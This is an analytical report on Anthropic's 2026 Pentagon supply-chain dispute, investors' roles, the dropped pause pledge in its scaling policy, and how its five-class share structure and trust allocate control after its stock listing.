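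The Washington designation still bars Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it anyway, because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has not softened its position, and the day after Anthropic's listing Michael told CNBC that the company's models were "definitely supply chain risks" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

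### What the investors did

The best account of the investors' part comes from the seven unnamed people who spoke to Reuters for *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, published on 4 March. Mathews interviewed six investors for Fortune the next day, in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). Together with Albergotti's reporting for Semafor, these accounts show the following:

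| Investor | Reported conduct | What it wanted from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked to Amodei about the dispute; he declined to take Anthropic's side with Hegseth | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Belonged to a trade group that wrote to the Pentagon | Unknown |
| Lightspeed and Iconiq, venture capital firms | Contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed solutions with other investors | A settlement, on unknown terms |
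| Unnamed investors | Approached contacts in the administration, or complained about Amodei's manner | A settlement and more diplomacy |
| J.D. Russell, Alpha Funds | Regretted that the dispute was public; urged realism about America's adversaries | Less publicity, perhaps a softer position |
| Jacques Tohme, Amerocap | Told Fortune that he disagreed with Anthropic's position | A different position, though he is not known to have asked for one |
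| Patrick Hable, 3 Comma Capital | Praised Amodei's decision | No change |
| Alberto Emprin, 3LB Seed Capital | Published an essay supporting Amodei | No change |

Amazon matters most here because it was a major shareholder and supplier, but it is hard to tell what it wanted. When Anthropic came up in Jassy's meeting with Hegseth, Jassy "demurred", according to two people briefed on the meeting. He may have thought Anthropic was wrong, or he may have been protecting Amazon's business with the government. But a broad ban would also have hurt Amazon, because Anthropic was the largest user of its Trainium chips. Jassy's comments to Amodei are not public.

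The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, was more outspoken. On 4 March it wrote that it was "concerned" about the use of a supply-chain designation in a "procurement dispute". The letter did not name Anthropic, and it let Amazon and Nvidia oppose the Pentagon's threat without objecting in their own names. In April, industry trade associations (2026) also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Both actions put pressure on the government and helped Anthropic.

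The backers' public silence is weak evidence that they deserted Anthropic, since the company had reportedly asked for it. One investor also told Albergotti that speaking up might further inflame the administration. Some of the large investors faced pressure from their own staff to support Anthropic's position. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that groups representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged those companies to refuse similar military demands. None of these accounts describes Google's dealings with Anthropic over the dispute.

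The investors in Fortune's sample disagreed with one another, but they probably had little power over Anthropic. Some had invested indirectly through special-purpose vehicles, which pool money for a single investment, and one had recently sold. Anthropic had about 270 other investors and had just raised $30 billion, so a small fund would have gained little leverage by threatening to skip the next round. A large investor could still have damaged the planned listing by losing confidence in the company, and the cloud companies had their usual power as suppliers.

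### Asking for a different tone or a different position

According to Reuters, some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials when they thought he should have cultivated them. "It's an ego and diplomacy problem," one person said. As reported, their complaint was about his manner rather than Anthropic's policy. None of the published accounts describes an investor asking Anthropic to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

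Some investors even told Reuters that Amodei could not be seen to give in without alienating employees and the consumers who had flocked to Claude because of his stance. These investors may have disliked the quarrel, but they had a financial reason to want him to keep his position.

But pressing for a "solution" can also mean pressing Anthropic to change its position. The Pentagon had set a deadline and insisted on all lawful uses, so Anthropic could only settle quickly if it accepted some version of that phrase or if the Pentagon backed down. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon suggested a middle course. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the deal prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon reflected those principles "in law and policy". An investor could easily have thought that a similar deal only required different wording, but Anthropic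 might have seen it as giving in, since it had just rejected a compromise that it thought left the safeguards unenforceable.

Investors wanted a different tone, and at least one disagreed with the position itself. It is unknown whether the most powerful investors wanted Anthropic to drop its exceptions. The discussions Reuters described focused on avoiding a ban that would stop all Pentagon contractors from using Anthropic's products, and an investor could want to avoid that ban while still agreeing with Amodei about surveillance.

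### What Anthropic conceded and what it kept

Amodei did change his tone, apologising for an angry internal memo he had written within hours of the announcements on 27 February. The Information published the memo on 4 March. In it, he criticised Trump and called OpenAI's employees "gullible", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. Semafor reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the memo leaked.

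On 5 March Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He wrote that Anthropic had much more in common with the Pentagon than differences. He offered to keep supplying Anthropic's models at a nominal price, with support from its engineers, for as long as the military needed to replace them.

Investors may have encouraged the apology, since it came a day after Reuters reported their complaints about his manner. But the leak was embarrassing and had endangered the negotiations, which is enough to explain the apology. Anthropic had made a more substantial concession earlier, when it dropped its other restrictions on military use. It did so as part of bargaining with its customer, and no one has linked that decision to an investor.

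Anthropic kept both exceptions and went ahead with its lawsuits. In November Michael still complained that the company banned battlefield management and weapons development. That list is much broader than the two prohibitions in Anthropic's petition, so the sides apparently still disagreed about what the company had offered.

Keeping the exceptions had a cost that is hard to measure. Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed such a sum. In April the Washington appeals court found the amount of harm unclear and cited evidence that Anthropic had benefited from its refusal. The evidence included Amodei's remark to employees, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the public saw the company "as the heroes (we're #2 in the App store now!)".

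Claude soon became the most downloaded app, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks, though some of that growth must have come before the dispute. Amodei could not have been sure of these gains when he refused, but they made the refusal easier to maintain. By the middle of March, even a board that cared only about profit might have supported him.

The trust probably still lacked a majority on the board. No public account describes a board vote on the refusal, a dispute among the directors or advice from the trustees. The investors relied on phone calls and persuasion, as one would expect if they could not replace the board. But investors in an ordinary start-up might well treat a founder the same way if the company's sales were growing so quickly. The only reason investors reportedly gave for doubting that Amodei would yield was the reaction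 of employees and consumers, not the trust or the company's status as a benefit corporation.

### The pledge to pause

While Anthropic was refusing to change its contract, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the plan for catastrophic risks that it had cited as an example in its letter on SB 1047. The earlier policy committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

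The new policy took effect the day Hegseth met Amodei, probably by coincidence. A rewrite of that size takes time to prepare, and Hegseth wanted fewer limits on military use of Claude, not faster development.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Semafor reported the change that month under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

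The argument depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. If it could finish a dangerous model today and its nearest rival needed another eight months, a six-month pause would delay the first such model by six months and still leave Anthropic two months ahead. If the rival were only one month behind, the same pause would delay the first such model by one month and leave Anthropic five months behind. The pause would be much less useful in the second case, and Anthropic would also lose its influence over how the technology develops.

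But the second case is the normal one when several developers are close together, so the new condition removes most of the old promise. The condition also leaves Anthropic to judge how large its lead is. A pledge to pause is most valuable when the company would rather continue, and competition is the most obvious reason to continue. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge. It could fairly answer that it had hoped other developers would make similar pledges or governments would require them, and that neither had happened on the scale it needed.

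Critics can see the dropped pledge as anticipatory restraint, in which executives act on what investors would want without being asked. In the same month, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, which was about 20 times its annual revenue rate using the $19 billion figure, or 27 times using the $14 billion figure. Investors pay that much because they expect rapid growth, and Anthropic's executives would have known that a long pause threatened it.

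No published evidence shows that investors asked for the change, or that Anthropic made it for their sake. Competition alone could explain it, since even a developer with no shareholders would worry about falling behind a reckless rival. But competition and investor pressure are hard to separate, because a developer needs enormous amounts of capital to compete at all and raises it by promising growth. Amodei had made a similar argument in his memo on Gulf money.

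Anthropic's board and trust had a more direct role in this decision than in most of the company's policy stances. The 2024 version of the policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, the trustees heard about the rewrite in advance. They may have agreed that a unilateral pause would do little good, or objected and lost. Either way, the trust did not preserve the pledge, and Anthropic's broad purpose as a benefit corporation allowed the directors to argue that continuing was better for humanity than pausing.

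### How a company's own promise differs from support for a law

A promise to pause applies only to the company that makes it, so if Anthropic stopped for three months, it alone would lose revenue while its competitors gained customers. Under a law that made every large developer stop, Anthropic would still lose some revenue, but its rivals couldn't use the time to overtake it. A company can therefore abandon a promise because its competitors won't match it and still sincerely support a law that would bind them all.

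Anthropic's later conduct is consistent with this. In June 2026, four months after dropping the pledge, it asked for a federal law with independent safety tests. It had made the same point about competition when it endorsed SB 53.

But supporting a law usually costs a company much less than a pause would. The law may never pass, and if it does, the company has time to prepare and often a chance to soften it. Investors have less reason to object to a letter to a legislator, which loses them little, than to a pause, which would reduce the value of their shares almost at once. A company that keeps writing such letters has not shown that it could resist its investors on a decision that would cost them a lot of money.

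A company can also withdraw its own promise whenever its directors agree. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for preventing developers from doing this quietly, but the law allows them to do it openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

The two exceptions in the Pentagon contract were also limits that Anthropic placed on itself, but it kept them. The most obvious difference is that refusing two uses endangered a small contract and an uncertain number of customers, while pausing could have endangered the whole business. Keeping the exceptions might have become just as risky if Hegseth's broadest ban had lasted and forced Amazon to choose between Anthropic and the military. But the formal letter was narrower, and Judge Lin blocked the California designation within a month, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to keep the exceptions at that level of risk.

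## June to November 2026: policy stances and founder control at the stock market listing

Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing on 1 June 2026, while the courts were still deciding its two lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation. It kept asking for regulation, even though a company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid controversy that could worry buyers and lower the price. It also arranged for its seven founders to hold a majority of the general shareholder vote after the listing, so new investors could not buy control.

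### What Anthropic asked for before the listing

Anthropic did not soften its position on state laws. In June it said Congress should not override them without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks. It also backed California's SB 813, a bill for independent checks on AI developers, in line with its complaint that self-reporting was no longer enough. Its second gift to Public First Action, in July, brought its total in the midterm election year to $40 million. That was about 0.03% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June.

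In September Amodei made a proposal that could cost investors much more, calling on AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to control how fast they develop their most powerful models. NPR quotes his argument that refusing to build AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

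Anthropic adopted the cheaper measure, evaluators, on its own, but made the more expensive one, slower releases, conditional on rivals slowing down too. Suppose, hypothetically, that the evaluators cost $50 million a year and that slower releases lose Anthropic 5% of its revenue to rivals. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, that 5% is about $3.4 billion a year, almost 70 times the cost of the evaluators. If every rival slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep most of that revenue. An investor who cared only about profit would have chosen the same condition, so the essay doesn't show that Anthropic could defy such an investor.

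Anthropic's business plan also makes it hard for the company to slow down alone. According to thezvi, the plan depends on using AI to speed up Anthropic's own AI research, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the AI tools that Anthropic's researchers use. Anthropic was not breaking a promise, because it had never offered to slow down alone, but the essay had clearly done little to restrain it.

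Amodei sounded less conditional on the day of the listing. According to NPR, he promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. The two positions are compatible if he meant that Anthropic would hold back a model until it passed its tests while continuing research at full speed, but they are harder to reconcile if a rival is about to overtake Anthropic and the tests need another year.

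On 29 September Amodei was at the White House with other AI executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (photograph in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord that day covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The signatories included Google and Nvidia, so two of Anthropic's investors accepted the same terms. The accord is unenforceable and much weaker than the law with independent tests that Anthropic had requested in June. Signing it required little of the company and gave it a chance to be seen cooperating with an administration that still excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

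Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "political backlash" against its advocacy and said that it expected to continue advocating, as Stanciuc reported. Investors who bought shares after reading this warning will find it hard to bring a legal claim that the company misled them. The warning may also have discouraged the people most likely to complain from buying shares.

The listing may still have affected Anthropic's tone. thezvi thought that the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic moderated how it described itself to investors but not what it asked of legislators. The evidence is mixed, because Anthropic also told buyers of its shares that its product could be an existential risk to humanity,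 which few companies do.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus divides its common stock into five classes, which separate ownership from control. The table combines Anthropic's own description with Lichtenberg's.

| Class | Holder | General shareholder vote | Claim on profits | Special feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | 49.9% in total, at one vote per share | Yes | The only class on sale to the public |
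| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1%, from one share | No | New share issues cannot dilute it |
| T | The trust | None | No | Elects and removes a majority of the authorised directors |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None; votes on certain limited matters | No | Expires with Class F |

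The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, and the Class F and Class A shareholders together elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’ to promote public*. Because Class F carries a majority of that vote, the founders can fill all three seats. The September draft prospectus named Dario and Daniela Amodei for two of them and left the third open. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock could elect their own director, but now outside investors cannot elect one without the founders' support.

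Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide how to cast the Class F vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder and at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member.

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. The seven holdings that Financial Express lists add up to 1.7 billion shares, including some options. At the listing price of $83 and a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, the whole company has about 18 billion shares. Amazon and Google hold 28.4% of them as Class N, and Lichtenberg puts another 5% or so in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, also as Class N. That leaves at most 12 billion Class A shares, of which the founders have roughly 14%. If they vote together, their total is therefore about

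50.1% + (14% × 49.9%) ≈ 57%

of the general vote, although they own less than a tenth of the company.

The founders had not held extra votes before. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, people familiar with the plan said it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public. Anthropic evidently did not consider the trust's existing right to elect a majority of the board enough protection for a listed company.

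Anthropic needed its existing shareholders to approve the new structure, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking them to do so. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) described the structure as closely modelled on that of Palantir, a data analysis company whose founders also keep control through special shares. The vote gave investors an unusual chance to ask Anthropic to be less outspoken on policy in exchange for their consent, but no public report suggests that they did. A threat to refuse would not have been very credible, since refusing might have delayed a listing that made them a great deal of money.

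Many investors in technology companies are used to founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. The most sought-after companies can most easily insist on founder control, so it may not have caused the difference. Even so, investors would have had little reason to see Class F as a warning. The unusual part of Anthropic's structure is the trust, which lets people with no stake in the company choose most of its directors.

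The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Controlled companies are exempt from some of the exchange's requirements, including the one for an independent committee on nominations and corporate governance. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to The Standard (2026). The power it gave to independent trustees has therefore allowed one of its top executives to help oversee its governance, although the trustees still choose their own four directors.

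### If one bloc had every Class A vote

Suppose that a bloc of investors wants Anthropic to stop backing AI regulation and controls every Class A vote, including those attached to the founders' own shares. No real group could obtain nearly that many votes. Buying just the Class A shares that the founders don't own would cost roughly $850 billion at the listing price. The bloc offers to keep Amodei as chief executive because it objects only to his politics.

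Investors could start with a shareholder resolution to end the company's campaign for regulation. If the founders voted their Class F shares against it, the resolution would fail by 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that Class A holders generally could not affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

The bloc would lose the election of directors by the same margin. Even if it won, it would fill only three of the seven seats. Its directors could read board papers and argue for a change, but the trust's four directors could outvote them. If one of the trust's seats were empty, as one was in early October, the bloc's directors could block some decisions but would still lack a majority.

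A takeover might not give investors control of the board either. In most listed companies, someone who buys all the voting shares can replace the directors. But Anthropic told investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger, an offer to buy out shareholders or the removal of directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report. Anthropic also acknowledged in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

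The bloc would do better to focus on persuading the founders. If it persuaded four of them, Class F and Class A would vote together, and the bloc would win every general vote. But the founders run the company, so if they changed their minds about regulation, they could stop campaigning for it, and the bloc's votes would be almost irrelevant.

A split among the founders offers a more interesting opening. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes. Seven people cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless somebody abstains, but if one founder left, the others could divide three against three. The Class F share would then copy the bloc, which would have 100% of the general vote. If only 60% of Class A votes supported the resolution, the result would be

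(60% × 49.9%) + (60% × 50.1%) = 60%,

just as in an ordinary company. The founders' protection therefore depends on their continuing to agree. Even after a split, though, the bloc could elect only three directors.

Founder control would be slow to lapse. According to Lichtenberg, Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. But The Straits Times reports that successors count towards the minimum, so a founder's death may not bring the end of Class F any closer. Each founder has pledged 80% of their equity to charity, and according to Lichtenberg a founder could give away as much as 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote.

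After Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. If each group contained one of the three general seats, the bloc would need three annual elections to win them all. The trust would still choose a majority of the directors, because its Class T share does not expire. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

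The bloc could also try to persuade the trust's directors, which is probably its best formal route and depends more on argument than on votes. These directors include Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, who have run large companies and know how political trouble can hurt a business. They may lawfully conclude that a campaign for regulation does more harm than good. If all four agreed with the bloc, they could tell Amodei to stop campaigning and replace him if he refused, without the founders' help. The trustees could remove those directors, but the trustees might agree with them too.

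Amazon and Google could not vote with the bloc even if they agreed with it. If they sold their shares to someone who could, Class A's total would still not rise above 49.9%.

The structure blocks investors who want more caution just as effectively. The Straits Times compares Anthropic with Meta, where Zuckerberg holds voting control. For years, Meta resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same issue. If Anthropic's founders turned against AI regulation, investors who wanted the company to support it would be outvoted by the same 50.1%.

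### How the trust can be dissolved

The bloc's last formal option is to get rid of the trust. NPR reports that this now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. The bloc might supply the majority but not the founders' approval, which any one of them could withhold.

In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors terminate the trust under the old rule. Under the certificate published in 2024, outside investors with 85% of all votes could in principle have changed the trust provisions without the founders, if enough directors agreed.

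The new rule closes that route, so the listing made the trust much safer from investors. But it may have made the trust easier for united founders to remove. They used to need a very large majority of other shareholders, and now a simple majority is enough. Much depends on which share classes Anthropic counts toward that majority, which NPR does not say. If Class F counts, the seven founders would have 50.1% by themselves, and the second condition would add nothing to the first.

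If the company counts only Class A, the founders would need other shareholders' votes. Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity. At $83 a share, that is about 2.8 billion shares, or roughly 23% of Class A. Adding the founders' 14% gives 37%, provided that the estimate excludes the founders' own holdings and that all the employees' shares can vote. The founders would still have to persuade outside investors holding another 13% or so. Those investors would regain some influence over the trust, but only once every founder opposed it.

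Employees may instead have influence through Class E, which carries votes only on special matters. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He found that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so an engineer who has pledged half her stock would have far more votes than a colleague who holds the same amount but has pledged little of it.

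By making these pledges, the people with the most Class E votes have shown that they care about more than their own wealth, which might make them reluctant to abolish a body meant to protect the mission. But a pledge also gives their chosen charities a reason to want a high share price. Someone who hopes to spend the money on preventing disease could sincerely believe that an overcautious trust was causing avoidable deaths.

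thezvi and NPR differ over who has to join the founders, but both treat the founders' consent as essential. Neither describes a way for outside investors to remove the trust by themselves. It is less clear what happens to the requirement for seven signatures after some founders have died or left. If only the remaining founders had to agree, the trust would become easier to dissolve over time, just as the end of Class F was making it the most powerful body in the company. If all seven original founders had to agree forever, one death could make the trust permanent.

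Anthropic has also considered what should happen if its Class T share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. The Standard reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic described such arrangements as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But the purpose is broad, and a new holder who could elect most of the directors would have plenty of room to interpret it.

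### Founders and employees against the trustees

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks the power to dissolve the trust could matter in a disagreement over safety. He gives the example of an advanced model that is ready for release but that somebody wants to test for another couple of months. The trust's directors could insist on the delay, but the founders and employees might "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights", he told NPR. They might not need a vote, because trustees who knew they would lose one could give way to survive, and outsiders would see only a model released on schedule.

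The same could happen with a policy stance. Suppose the founders oppose a safety bill because it would delay their next model by six months, while the trustees think Anthropic should support it. The trustees ask their four directors to overrule the founders. The founders reply that all seven of them are ready to dissolve the trust and that the employees will vote with them. The trustees must then decide whether to risk their power over every later decision for the sake of one bill, and they could reasonably decide not to.

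The trust therefore adds little while the founders support regulation, because their votes protect them from investors. The trust would matter if the founders changed their minds, but Tallarita's argument suggests that it is least secure in that case, because the founders it would have to resist can dissolve it.

He may overestimate how easily the seven founders would agree to abolish the trust. They left OpenAI together over safety and have worked together since, but such a plan would test their unity more than anything they have done so far, and any one of them could block it alone. Removing the trust would also cause a public scandal, because the company sells itself on trustworthiness, and some employees might leave.

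In April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because the model was very good at finding security flaws that hackers could use. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone, but it still limits Mythos to selected partners. Stavros Gadinis, who directs the Berkeley Center for Law and Business, told NPR that the alignment between the trust and the founders had helped them delay the release. But he added that they had felt they were "leading the pack" at the time.

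His second point weakens the example considerably. A company loses less by delaying when no rival is close, and under its revised policy Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead. Nobody has reported that the trust and the founders disagreed about Mythos, so the episode shows what they could do together but not which of them would prevail in a disagreement.

Anthropic's case for the structure starts with the founders, whom it calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Seven people share control, unlike at companies such as SpaceX, where a recent listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. No single founder can cast the Class F vote or dissolve the trust, and the founders cannot elect most of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management.

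Anthropic also told investors that it had chosen not to develop commercially attractive image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for its research and safety priorities, according to The Straits Times. A sceptic could answer that concentrating scarce computing power on its most successful products was good business anyway. But the company warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon other opportunities, NDTV Profit reports, so they had plenty of notice that profit was not its only aim.

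### The share price and the staff

Shareholders can affect a listed company by trading its shares as well as by voting. Before November, Anthropic learned what investors thought it was worth mainly when it raised money, a few times a year. Now its share price updates every few seconds during trading, and Amodei and his employees can watch it while he is still being interviewed about chips or state laws.

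Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. If a policy stance led to a government investigation and the shares fell by 5%, each would lose about $1 billion on paper. Under the pledge to give away 80%, charities would bear about $800 million of that loss and the founder $200 million. A founder with $4 billion left after donations is unlikely to change position on a California bill to avoid losing $200 million. The founder might hesitate longer over the $800 million if he or she believes the charities would use it well.

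The $232 billion estimate for employees' shares averages about $44 million across 5,300 employees if it excludes the founders' shares, or about $17 million per non-founder if it includes them. Actual amounts must vary enormously between someone who joined in 2021 and someone who joined last spring. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

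Wealth could make employees more likely either to defend Anthropic's policy stances or to oppose them. Anthropic attracted many people who cared about safety, and those who no longer need to work can resign if the company drops a principle. But employees who plan to sell shares next year have a reason to dislike anything that might lower the price before then. Recent recruits have the most to lose from a fall, since they received shares at high valuations and have had little time to sell. They can put pressure on managers without voting against a policy, because they may leave if a rival offers them better-performing stock.

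A lower share price would also make it more expensive to raise money, which Anthropic may need to do again to meet its computing commitments. To raise $50 billion at $83 a share, it would need to issue about 602 million shares. After a 20% fall, to $66.40, it would need to issue about 753 million. The extra 151 million shares are less than 1% of the company, so Anthropic could tolerate even a serious fall while it has plenty of cash. The effect would be much worse if the price collapsed just as several large bills came due.

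Amodei argued that the listing would strengthen the company's resolve by giving it more money. He has a point, since the public offering alone raised a record $81.3 billion, which Anthropic keeps even if investors later sell their shares. The founders also know that a fall in the share price cannot take away their votes.

Tallarita nonetheless expects the share price to put pressure on the company when safety decisions hurt profits. As with the pledge to pause, the argument is more convincing for a delayed model than for a letter supporting a bill. The important exception is a stance that provokes the government. The share price would then fall because of officials' retaliation, and investors would be passing the government's pressure on to the company.

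Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. These employees kept at least 90% of their shares that day, so they still had a strong interest in how the market would react to Amodei's next speech.
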